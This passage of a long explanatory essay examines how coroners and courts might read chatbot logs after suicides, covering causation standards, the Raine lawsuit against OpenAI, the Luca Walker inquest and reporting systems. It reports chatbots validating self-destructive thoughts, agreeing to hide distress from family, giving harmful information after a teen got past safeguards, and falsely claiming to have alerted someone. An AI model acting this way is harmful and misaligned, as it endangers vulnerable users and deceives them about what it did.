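An account may also contain another person's messages if two people shared the device, and someone with two accounts may have kept the most troubling messages in the other one. Even accurate excerpts can mislead, depending on who selects them. The Times reports Reiley's complaint that Harry could not refer her daughter to a mental health professional. She seems to have meant that it could not alert one, because the log contains advice to see a therapist. Someone who read only that article could easily think the chatbot never suggested seeing one. For every excerpt that a family or company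 relies on, the coroner should ask the reader what came before and after it, and whether the chatbot usually replied that way.

Most of a person's life happens outside the log. Nobody knows whether Rottenberg called the crisis line or how much of Harry's advice she followed, though phone records might show whether she called. If M. stopped writing for a week, M. may have been too ill to type or away on holiday. A chatbot's own statements also need checking. Chatbots in the Stanford logs often claimed abilities they lacked, so a statement such as "I'll keep this private" or "I've let someone know" is not evidence that the chatbot did so.

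### Limits on reading

British law already limits how much the police can take from a phone. The UK government's *Extraction of information* factsheet says that requests to victims and witnesses must be necessary and proportionate, and that safeguards should ensure that police take only relevant information. A statutory code, the UK government's *Extraction of information from electronic devices* (2022), sets out how to use these powers, one of which concerns investigations of deaths. A coroner's reader could follow the same principle with these rules:

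1. Search before reading. Start with words related to distress and self-harm, the last 30 days, and the days around events that informants have dated.
2. Read enough around each result to understand it, then ask the coroner before going further. The coroner records the reason for the decision.
3. Mask third parties before anyone else sees a passage.
4. Work from one copy on a computer that is not connected to the internet. Nobody prints, photographs or emails any of it, and notes refer to message numbers instead of quoting.
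5. Record who opened which dates, when and why. The record should not repeat what the passages say.

Searching does not require another company's help, because OpenAI's export viewer runs in the reader's own browser and does not upload the files.

To mask identities, the Stanford team used software that finds names, email addresses and phone numbers and replaces them with fake ones. This keeps the text readable, but the software can miss descriptions that identify someone without a name, such as "the one who dropped out of my course and moved back in with her gran". It may also make a person's full name and nickname look like two different people. A reader should check its work by hand and give each person a single label, such as "Friend A", while the coroner keeps the key.

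At two minutes a page, a person would need 60 hours to read a log as long as Rottenberg's. An AI model could do the first search, and it would recognise more indirect language than a list of keywords. The Stanford results are a rough guide to how far to trust it. The researchers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that a model marked as suicidal, and 82 of the 133 that it marked as violent. They had set a strict threshold for those codes to reduce false alarms. A death review should set a looser one, because a person can dismiss a false alarm in seconds but may never find a message the model missed.

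The team also tested the model on 280 random messages, each checked against one code. Most of the human readers agreed that 25 of the messages matched. The model missed six of those and reported 30 matches that the readers rejected. Newer models may do much better, but a reviewer should still test the model they choose on messages that people have already coded. The reviewer should also keep a record of the model's exact version and instructions, because the same model can give different answers on different runs.

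The other risk is to privacy, because sending the log to an online AI service gives M.'s secrets to another company, or back to the one under investigation. Running a model with downloadable weights on the disconnected computer would be safer. Nobody should ask the model to summarise M.'s state of mind, because a fluent summary would influence readers before they had seen the evidence.

### M.'s log and the friend

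In the invented case, M.'s log covers about 150 days. Suppose the search finds something on 40 of them. The reader also reads 11 of the other 110, chosen at random, and finds nothing relevant. This is weak reassurance, because if 25 of the 110 days did contain something relevant, a random sample of 11 would still miss all of them about one time in 20. The coroner therefore lets the reader continue through the whole log, and records that the search alone could have missed too much. If the search and the sample had found only coursework, the coroner might reasonably have stopped there.

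The reader does not search for the friend's name, because a search would gather everything M. repeated about the friend into one place. When the friend comes up while reading, the reader considers whether the passage matters for what it shows about M. or only about the friend. Suppose M. lay awake on nine nights in January worrying about something the friend had confided. The reader would record the dates and that M. was losing sleep over a friend's problem, but not what the problem was.

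The second reader receives the four randomly chosen weeks of logs with the friend already masked, and codes them with the same codebook. If the two readers disagree about a passage, the coroner reads only that passage.

The exception is danger to a living person. If M. wrote that the friend was also thinking about suicide, the reader stops reading and reports this and the friend's name to the coroner the same day. Someone should then contact the friend at once, without waiting for the interviews in June.

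## Judging whether the conversation contributed to the death

Even if the two readers of M.'s conversations agreed on every code, they would know only what M. and the chatbot wrote, not whether the conversations contributed to M.'s death. To judge that, the coroner also has to estimate what M. would have done if the chatbot had replied differently, or if M. had never used a chatbot.

### Five possible roles

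Researchers call this imagined alternative a counterfactual. People who disagree about whether a chatbot "caused" a death may be imagining different alternatives, so it helps to distinguish the roles a chatbot can play and state which alternative each is being compared with.

| Possible role | The alternative to imagine | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It supplied something the person lacked, such as an idea or a justification | The same days without that reply | The person had not met it before, could not easily have found it elsewhere, and acted on it |
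| It deepened isolation or a delusion | The same months with replies that did not go along with it | The isolation or belief grew after such replies and eased during breaks |
| It failed to interrupt a crisis | The same conversation with a competent reply | There was still time, and the person had acted on similar advice before |
| It helped | The same months without a chatbot | The person sought care, or got through a bad night, after its replies |
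| It only recorded what was happening | The same months without a chatbot | The person's state changed in the same way whether or not they were using it |

The same log can support different conclusions, depending on what the chatbot is compared with. If a chatbot gave a lonely student somewhere to talk at 3 a.m. but later mishandled a crisis, it may have been better than no chatbot but worse than a competent one. The company will want to compare it with no chatbot, and the family's lawyers will want to compare it with a safer one.

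Sophie Rottenberg's mother thinks ChatGPT made it easier for her daughter to hide how ill she was. To test that, a reviewer has to ask whom Rottenberg would have told without the chatbot. If she would have told her therapist, the chatbot did harm by being available, but if she would have told nobody, it mostly recorded a secret she would have kept anyway.

The conversations and a person's symptoms can also make each other worse. In Psychiatric Times' *The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025), the psychiatrist Dr Hyler describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent more than 300 hours in three weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and became convinced that he had made great discoveries. His friends noticed he was sleeping less. Brooks is alive and suing OpenAI. Hyler thinks the chatbot accelerated the problem but did not create it. That may be right, but if someone loses sleep because of the conversations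 and talks more because they can't sleep, no fact settles how much of the harm came from the conversations and how much from the lost sleep. A reviewer can more usefully ask whether different replies would have broken the cycle.

Investigators who ask whether a better reply would have prevented the death also need to specify the period they mean. A better reply might have got someone through one night without making them well, and that would still have mattered because many suicidal crises pass.

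### What a coroner must find

Before recording that something contributed to a death, a coroner in England and Wales has to decide how sure to be and how large the contribution must be, two questions that are easy to confuse.

In 2020, the UK Supreme Court settled how sure an inquest must be to reach a conclusion such as "suicide". James Maughan had died in prison, and the coroner thought the jury could not safely conclude "suicide" because they could not be sure beyond reasonable doubt that he had meant to die. The jury instead wrote a short narrative finding that he probably had. His brother argued that this was unlawful. The court disagreed by three to two and held that the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, applies to every short-form conclusion, according to the press summary of *R (on the application of Maughan) (Appellant) v Her Majesty’s Senior Coroner* (2020).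 Lady Arden reasoned that an inquest is not a criminal trial, that two standards in one inquest made no sense, and that the criminal standard would leave suicides under-recorded. The dissenters thought that the coroners' rules had already fixed the criminal standard and that only Parliament could change it.

To find that an act contributed to a death, a coroner only has to find that its contribution was more than trivial, not that the person would have lived without it. The act can contribute by worsening the person's mental health. Doughty Street Chambers' *Dove (Part 1)* (2023) explains that Lady Justice Whipple held this in the case of Jodey Whiting, who died in 2017, two weeks after the Department for Work and Pensions wrongly stopped her benefits. The first inquest recorded only "suicide", and in 2023 the Court of Appeal ordered another.

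Under the two rules together, a coroner who is 60% sure that a chatbot's replies made a small but real difference can record a contribution. Oddly, a coroner cannot record one if they think there is a 40% chance that the replies were the main reason for the death and a 60% chance that they made no difference.

Whiting's mother had told the first inquest that she blamed the department. The new evidence was a psychiatrist's report on how losing the benefits had probably affected Whiting's state of mind, which Whipple thought far stronger than relatives' beliefs. A coroner judging a chatbot's effect should therefore ask a psychiatrist to read the relevant passages. But psychiatrists have only a few years' experience with patients who confide in chatbots, compared with decades with patients who lose their income, so their opinions on a chatbot's effect deserve less weight for now.

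The ruling allows coroners to investigate the causes of mental decline but doesn't require them to in every case. In July 2026, Doughty Street Chambers applied the ruling to social media data, arguing that coroners can hardly justify failing to seek the data when they cannot know beforehand whether it will help. The same reasoning applies to chat logs. Any finding must use neutral wording, so a coroner could write that the chatbot did not suggest contacting anyone on a certain night, but should not call this a missed opportunity.

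"More than trivial" is a low standard, and an exam, a quarrel or an unanswered message could meet it too. A coroner who investigates only the chatbot will make it look more important than it was. To be fair, the coroner should apply the same test to every serious possible contributor, even if some of the findings never need to become public.

### Suicide as an intervening act

American civil juries also decide on the balance of probabilities, but the family has to prove more. In California, the company's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the death. It need not be the only cause, but it normally does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. The jury therefore normally has to consider whether the person would have died anyway, a question Whipple told coroners they need not answer.

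The alternative a jury must imagine depends on the claim. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn. A jury deciding the design claim has to imagine Adam Raine talking to a safer ChatGPT, while the warning claim requires it to imagine a warning that he or his parents would have acted on.

American courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a deliberate choice that breaks the causal chain between someone's earlier wrong and the death. A California appeal court set out exceptions in Tate v. Canonica in 1960. Someone who was merely careless is liable if the resulting distress left the person who died unable to resist the suicidal impulse. Someone who intended to cause serious distress can be liable even if the person could have resisted. Hospitals and jails can also be liable because they have taken charge of the person.

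In 1988 California's Supreme Court refused to extend that kind of duty to a church whose pastors had counselled a suicidal young man. The court reasoned that the pastors were not therapists and had no duty to refer him to one. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is more like a pastor than a hospital. The families could reasonably reply that ChatGPT, unlike a pastor, was designed and sold as a product, and that a maker can be liable for a defective product without having taken charge of anyone.

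The exception for intent may help explain a change in the Raine case. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary written from the family's side, the amended complaint moves from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, alleging that OpenAI twice weakened its suicide safeguards to keep users engaged. But weakening a safeguard on purpose is different from intending to distress the user, so the allegation does not clearly fall under the exception. It may better support a claim for punitive damages.

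When a user kills someone else, a crime intervenes between the conversation and the death, and the company's liability depends largely on whether it could have foreseen that crime. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

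No court is known to have decided in 2026 whether a chatbot contributed to a death. The April ruling in the Soelberg estate's case was about whether two suits could run at once. The closest verdict concerns social media. According to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, a Los Angeles judge let stand a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google, won by a young woman who said a childhood addiction to their platforms had damaged her mental health. A jury can therefore accept that a digital product harmed someone's mental health. But that plaintiff is alive, so her lawyers did not have to explain why a suicide should not break the chain of causation.

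### The Raine dispute

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that over several months it became his closest confidant, tried to displace his ties to his family, and validated even his most self-destructive thoughts (O'Brien and Ortutay, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*, 2025). OpenAI relies heavily on the same chat log as his parents do, but replies in a filing that "his death, while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

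In the family's best-known figures, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, according to the complaint, as summarised by Tech Policy Press. ChatGPT's higher count does not by itself establish that it did harm. Its replies are usually longer than a user's messages, and every referral to the American crisis line, whose name contains the word "suicide", would have raised the count. Investigators can tell which mentions did harm only by reading the surrounding text.

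The complaint also states that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that the weekly number rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025. Just over half of the flagged messages scored 50% confidence or less, while 181 scored above 50%, including 23 above 90%. The flags are still the most useful of the family's numbers, because the software produced them before anybody knew how the conversations would end. If the flags are accurate, OpenAI's systems detected a worsening crisis for months, but the flags do not show whether anyone at the company saw it.

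The amended complaint adds a percentage. *News Alert* gives the share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language as 1.6% in January, 11% in March and 17% in April, while his use grew from a few dozen chats a day to 200 and then 300. Multiplying the two gives about one such chat every day or two in January and 51 a day in April:

300 × 0.17 = 51

That makes about 560 over the first 11 days of April, well above the 377 messages the software flagged in all. The two figures can't be counts of the same thing. The percentage may include ChatGPT's own words, or any mention of the subject. A reviewer would need the definition before using either figure.

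The family links the rise to 12 February 2025, when OpenAI published new behavioural rules for its models. *News Alert* says the ban on encouraging self-harm was reduced to an instruction to take care in risky situations. TIME reports that another part of the document still prohibited the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so *News Alert* overstates the change. The publication date also does not show whether or when the model Adam was using began to behave differently.

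A larger problem is that the percentages would have risen in much the same way if Adam had been getting worse for other reasons and telling ChatGPT about it. One person's figures from before and after the rules changed are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but comparing them with other users' figures might be. If the new rules drew people into such conversations, self-harm content should have risen among similar users at about the same time, and OpenAI has the data to check.

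OpenAI's strongest evidence is that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The chatbot therefore often detected danger, which is hard to reconcile with constant encouragement. But the complaint's allegation that it often offered no crisis resources, reported by Fortune (2025), could also be true. If 100 referrals had each answered a different flagged message, about 277 flagged messages would have received none, though many of those may have been false alarms. Investigators also cannot tell from the total what else those replies contained, or whether Adam followed any of the referrals. A human counsellor would have realised by the fiftieth referral that referrals alone were not working.

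OpenAI also points to risk factors that Adam said he had shown for several years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts. This history makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without the chatbot, and it counts against any claim that ChatGPT created his suicidal thoughts. It does not rule out that ChatGPT contributed to his death, because somebody who is already vulnerable may be easier to harm. Jodey Whiting had also been seriously ill for years, and the Court of Appeal still thought a coroner could find that losing her benefits had made her worse.

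According to the filing, Adam also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. His account may reflect how he felt, but it is poor evidence of what those people did, since they were not part of the conversation. His parents allege that ChatGPT was cutting him off from his family at the time, which, if true, could have affected how he saw them. OpenAI asked for the memorial records to test the claim of isolation. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of finding fault in everyone else.

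On the public evidence, the claim that ChatGPT failed to interrupt a crisis looks stronger than the claim that it started one. It is much harder to judge from excerpts whether a better response would have saved Adam. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, so outsiders may eventually be able to check more of the argument.

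The case is now part of the San Francisco group. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lawyers had told him in July that there could be 50 or more suits, and the litigation could last for years, as Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

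### What many cases can add

Researchers can't observe how one person's life would have gone with a different chatbot, but they can compare groups. Counting deaths among chatbot users is not enough, because tens of thousands of users would be expected to die each year even if chatbots had no effect.

Many psychological autopsies are case-control studies, which compare people who died with similar living people. Take an invented study in which 80 of 200 people who died had used a chatbot heavily in their last month, against 50 of 200 living people of the same age and sex. The odds ratio compares the odds of heavy use in the two groups:

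(80 ÷ 120) ÷ (50 ÷ 150) = 2

The odds of heavy use are twice as high among those who died. But depressed people may use chatbots more because they are depressed. Researchers could compare those who died with living people who were equally depressed, but if chatbots deepen depression, this would hide some of the harm. Where records exist, it would be better to match people on how depressed they were before they started using a chatbot. Bereaved relatives may also have searched harder for signs of chatbot use than the relatives of living people.

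A case-crossover study avoids some of this by comparing each person with themselves. The epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure described the design in 1991 as a way to study what triggers sudden events such as heart attacks. Researchers compare the period just before the event with an earlier control period in the same person's life. Upbringing, personality and long-standing illness are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain a difference between them.

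In another invented example, researchers study 40 deaths, comparing each person's last day with the same weekday two weeks earlier. They find that 18 people used a chatbot heavily on the last day but not on the control day, and 6 did the reverse. The other 16 did the same on both days and drop out of the calculation:

odds ratio = 18 ÷ 6 = 3

The estimate is rough because it is based on so few people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 7.6. Still, chance alone would not often produce such an uneven split.

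Worsening distress easily could. Assume that the chatbot has no effect on anyone. On an ordinary day, each person has a 25% chance of using it heavily. On a day of severe distress the chance is 50%, because they want someone to talk to. All 40 were severely distressed on their last day, and none of them on the control day. The expected numbers are:

- heavy use on the last day only: 40 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 15
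- heavy use on the control day only: 40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 5

The odds ratio is again 3, although the chatbot did not contribute to the death. A person's decision to die might also lead to the chatbot use, for example if they spend their last day using a chatbot to write to their family.

Researchers can look for signs that distress led to both the heavier AI use and the death. They could pick control days when the person was also in distress, such as days after a sleepless night. They could also check whether the person sent more texts or watched more videos on the last day. If all phone use tripled, distress is the likelier explanation. The best test would probably use changes of model version, because users do not choose when a company changes its model. If the replies affect the risk, the odds ratio should differ between versions, whereas there is no reason to expect people's distress to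 change on a release date.

The Human Line reports contain a hint of this kind. Morrin and colleagues found that the harms people described had mostly begun between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic. The researchers caution that the timing may only reflect growing use. The reporting form also opened in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report something recent. The clinicians also agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.35) on whether an account described a first mental illness, which is one of the first things needed to judge cause.

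The case-crossover design can detect only triggers. Someone isolated by a chatbot over five months would probably be using it heavily on both days, and so would be among the 16 who drop out of the analysis. The Raines mostly allege slow harm of this kind, so a finding of no effect would not rule it out.

Even a sound result is hard to apply to a single death. If heavy use tripled the odds of dying that day, about two thirds of the deaths after heavy use would not have happened then, because (3 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67. Some American courts accept a doubling of risk as evidence that an exposure more likely than not caused one person's illness. But at the bottom of the confidence interval, the share of deaths attributable to heavy use is only about a sixth. That share is also an average across many people, and a coroner who has read M.'s log knows details about M. that it doesn't reflect.

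### A graded finding

Drug safety specialists have a way to judge single cases without certainty. When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, they can use the World Health Organization's six categories, which range from "certain" to "unassessable". The choice depends on timing, other possible explanations, and whether the patient improved after stopping the drug. A chat log can contain similar evidence if the person took breaks from the chatbot. If M. slept better during a week without it and worse after going back, that is some evidence of an effect, though M. may have stopped because things were already improving.

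A death review could use a simpler scale and apply it separately to each role, including help:

| Grade | Estimated chance that the effect was real and more than trivial |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | Below 20% |
| Possible | 20% to 50% |
| Probable | Above 50%, up to 90% |
| Very probable | Above 90% |
| Cannot judge | Too much of the record is missing |

An English coroner could record that the conversation contributed to the death only if the contribution was graded "probable" or higher. Reviewers should separately state how confident they are in each grade. A reviewer with the complete log may be highly confident in a grade of "possible" because further evidence is unlikely to change it. If half the log is missing, new evidence could raise or lower the same grade.

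Nobody can tell a 45% chance from a 55% one, so two honest reviewers will sometimes disagree about cases near the 50% line. But the law already requires coroners to choose a side of that line, and a reviewer who writes "possible, low confidence" at least tells the family how close the choice was, which they couldn't learn from "the chatbot played a part."

In the invented case of M., who died on 1 March, suppose OpenAI preserved the conversation M. deleted on 20 February but had already erased the temporary chat of 10 February. In November, M. wrote about weeks without sleep, the chatbot suggested seeing a doctor, and M. saw one nine days later. The friend noticed M. withdrawing in December. From late January, the chatbot agreed in a few replies that M.'s parents did not need to know how bad things were. On 24 February, M. wrote about being a burden to everyone, and the chatbot replied sympathetically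 but did not ask about safety or suggest contacting anyone.

| Role | Grade | Confidence | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied something M. lacked | Unlikely | Moderate | The reader found nothing of the kind, but one chat is gone |
| Deepened isolation | Possible | Low | M. withdrew before the replies that supported secrecy, which may still have prolonged it |
| Failed to interrupt a crisis | Possible | Moderate | There were five days left, and M. had taken such advice in November but ignored it twice in February |
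| Helped | Probable | High | The log and the medical records agree about the doctor |

Much of the rest of the log only records what M. was going through. None of the possible harmful roles reaches "probable", so the coroner should not record that the conversations contributed to the death. The coroner may still describe the 24 February exchange neutrally as part of the background.

The sleeplessness, the January exam and the parents' separation need grades too. M.'s father may dread the grade for the separation more than anything about the chatbot, and he should hear it privately, with the reasons. Because M.'s mother may hear "possible" as a yes and his father may hear it as a no, the coroner should tell them both that the conversations probably did not contribute to M.'s death, but that nobody can rule it out.

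## Reporting findings to those who can prevent more deaths

M.'s coroner cannot record that the conversations contributed to the death, but may still have to warn OpenAI about the reply of 24 February, which included no question about safety. In England and Wales, a coroner's duty to warn depends on the danger to other people, and a similar reply could endanger someone else even if this one made no difference to M.

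### The duty to warn

A coroner must send a prevention of future deaths report if something in the investigation has made them concerned about a continuing risk of other deaths and they believe somebody should act to reduce it. The report goes to whoever may have the power to act, such as a hospital, a minister or a company. Under the Chief Coroner's guidance, *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), the first condition is a fairly low threshold, and the risk need not have helped cause the death. Whether somebody should act is a matter of judgment, so two coroners could reach opposite opinions on the same facts without either being wrong.

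The official template for these reports, the Chief Coroner's *Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), suggests at most 500 words on the circumstances of the death and 250 on the coroner's concerns, and tells coroners to leave out living people's names. M.'s coroner could explain the reply of 24 February within those limits without mentioning the separation or the friend.

The coroner has to describe the danger without recommending a remedy. M.'s coroner could write that ChatGPT did not ask about safety, but not that OpenAI should make it ask. The restriction matters because someone who has studied one death is poorly equipped to design a safeguard for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's engineers may know, for example, that a blunt question about suicide makes some users close the conversation.

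The recipient has 56 days to reply, and the coroner can extend the deadline. The reply must either list what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it will do nothing. The Chief Coroner normally publishes both the coroner's report and the reply. After that the coroner has no further role. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs*, coroners do not assess whether a reply is adequate, and they cannot enforce action or punish a recipient who ignores them. The only sanction for not replying is being named in a list that the judiciary publishes twice a year.

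Coroners usually send the report within ten working days of the end of the inquest. They can send it earlier if the danger is urgent and narrow enough to consider separately from the rest of the case. For chatbots, an early report may be more useful, since a company can replace a model several times before an inquest ends. But a coroner cannot withdraw a report, even one based on a misunderstanding, so M.'s coroner should first confirm with OpenAI which model version produced the reply.

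The coroner can also ask OpenAI what it has changed since then. If the company has already dealt with the danger, the coroner has nothing left to report. But releasing a newer model should not be enough to satisfy the coroner. OpenAI should be able to show how the current version responds to similar messages, and if it has not tested this, the concern remains.

The guidance allows coroners to consider whether there is any realistic prospect that the recipient will act. This makes sense for a hospital that has no money for another ward, but for technology companies abroad it could mean that the firms most likely to ignore warnings receive the fewest. Even if a company does nothing, regulators, other companies and other coroners can learn about the danger from a published report. Coroners can send copies to anyone who may find the report useful, so a report to OpenAI should also go to Ofcom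 and the government's technology department.

### What happens to the reports

Coroners issued 569 of these reports in 2023, according to Community Living's *Reducing risks of further deaths*. The article quotes Thomas Teague, a former Chief Coroner, who thought the reports could achieve a great deal but stressed that preventing future deaths is not the main purpose of a coroner's investigation. Likewise, under the guidance, a coroner has no duty to look for evidence about wider dangers and should not lengthen an inquest to hear it. So unless someone examines the chatbot's replies for another reason, the coroner may never have anything to report.

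The Independent Advisory Panel on Deaths in Custody, which advises ministers, reviewed reports on deaths in prisons and other places of detention. Coroners told the panel that recipients often dealt with their concerns only cursorily or not at all, and families described the system as "nothing more than a paper exercise" (IAPDC, 2023). Prisons and hospitals at least have inspectors who may follow up, but chatbot companies have no equivalent. Reports about health and social care providers, for example, also go to the Care Quality Commission, which can investigate them, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's *Future Death Reports 2026* (2026).

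It is also hard to find out how often coroners have raised the same concern. Conference slides by Carter (2026) quote a study that found only one in five reports about suicides was in the correct category on the official website. The judiciary has since stopped categorizing new reports, because people can search the full text of everything published since January 2023. But a search for "ChatGPT" would miss a report that refers only to "an online application". Researchers at three universities run an independent index, the Preventable Deaths Tracker, but nobody is officially responsible for checking whether recipients kept their promises.

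### Reports to online services

The best-known precedent for a report about a chatbot is a coroner's report about social media. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide. In 2022 the coroner found that this material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. He then sent a report to Meta, Pinterest, Twitter, Snapchat and the government. According to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022), he asked the government to consider an independent regulator for online content and laws to protect children from it.

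Parliament passed the Online Safety Act a year later, with Ofcom as the regulator. Ministers had introduced the bill before the inquest, so the report did not create the law, though the publicity probably made it harder to weaken. The case shows that a coroner can warn an American technology company and be taken seriously, but the report came almost five years after Molly's death. Part of the delay came from Meta. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), the charity her family set up, complains that the company failed to follow the coroner's directions, forcing the family to seek an adjournment just before the inquest was due to begin. Meta did not disclose examples of more than 1,000 posts Molly had engaged with until the month before the hearing took place.

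The law now gives coroners more help in obtaining evidence, but a second case shows how a company can still withhold it. *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025), an assistant coroner's report to Google, concerns a 16-year-old who died in November 2023. Gritt found that an online forum had probably reinforced the boy's decision to end his life and so contributed to his death. Gritt had asked Ofcom to use its power under section 101 of the Online Safety Act to obtain evidence from Google about Leo's online activity. Google supplied nothing. Gritt understood its position to be that its American company held the data and that American law prohibited compliance.

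Gritt took no side on the legal question. The police had been able to investigate only because Leo's parents could give them what they believed were his usernames and passwords. He wrote that without these, his investigation would have been incomplete on a matter of grave concern. He argued that inquests help prevent deaths, so a company's ability to frustrate them is a risk to life. This is a clever use of the duty because it lets a coroner report a lack of evidence as a danger in itself. A coroner who cannot obtain a system record from OpenAI could make the same argument.

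It is less clear what such a report would achieve. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) lists 40 reports in which coroners raised concerns about suicide forums, a related danger, or both. Heaven (2025) sent one of the later reports about online suicide material, *Rhiannon Williams*, to Ofcom and the technology department on 12 March 2025. Ofcom (2025) replied 56 days later, on 7 May, offering condolences and writing that the coroner's concerns were important as it began to enforce the new Act. Ofcom could not have enforced the Act before it was in force, but coroners who send 40 warnings about overlapping dangers are not getting a fast response. The foundation wants a national body to follow up on their reports.

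### The Luca Walker inquest

Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, died in May 2025, and the inquest took place in Winchester in March 2026. Police recovered his phone and found 14 farewell messages to family and friends, according to Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, an automated digest of news coverage. They also found that he had used ChatGPT shortly after midnight on the night he died. A detective told the inquest that the chatbot had prompted him to seek help but then gave him harmful information.

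His parents had not known he was struggling. Friends described a culture of bullying at his former school. An earlier student's death had affected him, according to the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, who recorded a conclusion of suicide. Wilkinson was concerned about the influence of AI chatbots but said he could not mandate changes. OpenAI responded that it was updating ChatGPT to detect distress better and direct users to support.

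The coverage does not mention any finding that ChatGPT contributed to the death. However, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), asserts that the system's failure "directly contributed to his death" and that this establishes a causal link. An AI wrote the entry, which is labeled as such, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. But anyone who counts the monitor's entries will count this one as a death that a chatbot helped cause. The AI inferred causation because the death followed the conversation, but the death would also have followed the conversation if the conversation had made no difference.

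Wilkinson apparently did not send OpenAI a report. The judiciary does not seem to have published one about Walker, or any that names a chatbot. A report written in April would probably have appeared by the summer, because eight of the ten reports listed for 18 to 25 June 2026 on the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Prevention of Future Death Reports* page appeared exactly 56 days after they were written. But the Chief Coroner can withhold a report if redactions would make it unclear or if publishing it carries risks that she cannot reduce, so its absence is not conclusive.

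Wilkinson was right that he could not mandate changes, but no coroner can, and coroners still send hundreds of reports every year. He may have thought that OpenAI's updates had already dealt with the danger, which would have been a lawful reason not to send one. A report would still have been worth sending unless OpenAI had shown him evidence that the updates worked. The company would have had a duty to state publicly what it had changed and when, or why it was changing nothing. A British court might struggle to enforce that duty against an American company, but the only sanction for British recipients is being named on the list of non-responders, and OpenAI could be named there too.

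### What death registries record

The United States has no national equivalent of these reports, but it collects far more systematic information about violent deaths. State health departments combine death certificates with police files and coroner or medical examiner reports, and send the results without names to the National Violent Death Reporting System, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The system covers suicides and homicides in every state and records circumstances such as a recent argument or job loss, along with a short written summary. Researchers can therefore study how often a particular problem came before a suicide, which they can't do with 569 warnings.

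Australia's National Coronial Information System stores documents, including police summaries, post-mortem reports and coroners' findings, for deaths reported to coroners in Australia and New Zealand. Only approved users can search it, but a researcher with access could search thousands of police summaries for the word "chatbot".

Both systems would record a user's suicide whether or not anybody blamed a chatbot, which is a great advantage over lawsuits and news reports. But the record would mention the chatbot only if somebody had written it down. About five months after Sophie Rottenberg died, a friend found her chatbot conversations, so the official file on her death probably contains nothing about AI. The cheapest way to improve both systems would be to add a field for the answer to the screening question about recent chatbot use. The field would need an "unknown" option, because otherwise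 a blank would look like a no.

The registries also contain no information from the company. A police summary might mention that someone had used a chatbot the night before, but it would not give the model version or show whether safety software had flagged anything. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) compares this with social media, where a lack of public data delayed action and companies' voluntary commitments largely failed. It concludes that legislators should act on chatbots now while closing the information gap, even though the scientific evidence is still developing.

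### What companies must report

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, comes closest to this subject. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and what procedures they follow when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain anything that identifies a user, which protects privacy well, but companies do not have to include deaths in them.

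The number of referrals will also be hard to interpret. OpenAI states that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Depending on how a company counts, he alone could add as many referrals to the state's total as 100 people who were each referred once. An increase might mean that more users were in danger, that the software had become better at detecting danger, or that the chatbot had started adding a phone number to every reply. The figures would be more useful if companies also had to report how many people were referred and how many of them were referred many times.

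California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act are laws on AI incidents that apply to a handful of the most advanced AI developers. Mengesha and colleagues explain that these laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require companies to publish what they report. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. One user's suicide falls far below that threshold, and even a school shooting might not reach it.

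The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including those that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice have ten days to make a first report of a death after learning that their model was involved. A company may therefore have to report a single user's suicide, but only if it knows about the death and accepts, or at least reasonably suspects, that its model led to it. A company that denies in court that its chatbot caused a death, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, has a reason to tell the regulator the same.

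| System | Who supplies the information | Would one user's suicide have to be reported? | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
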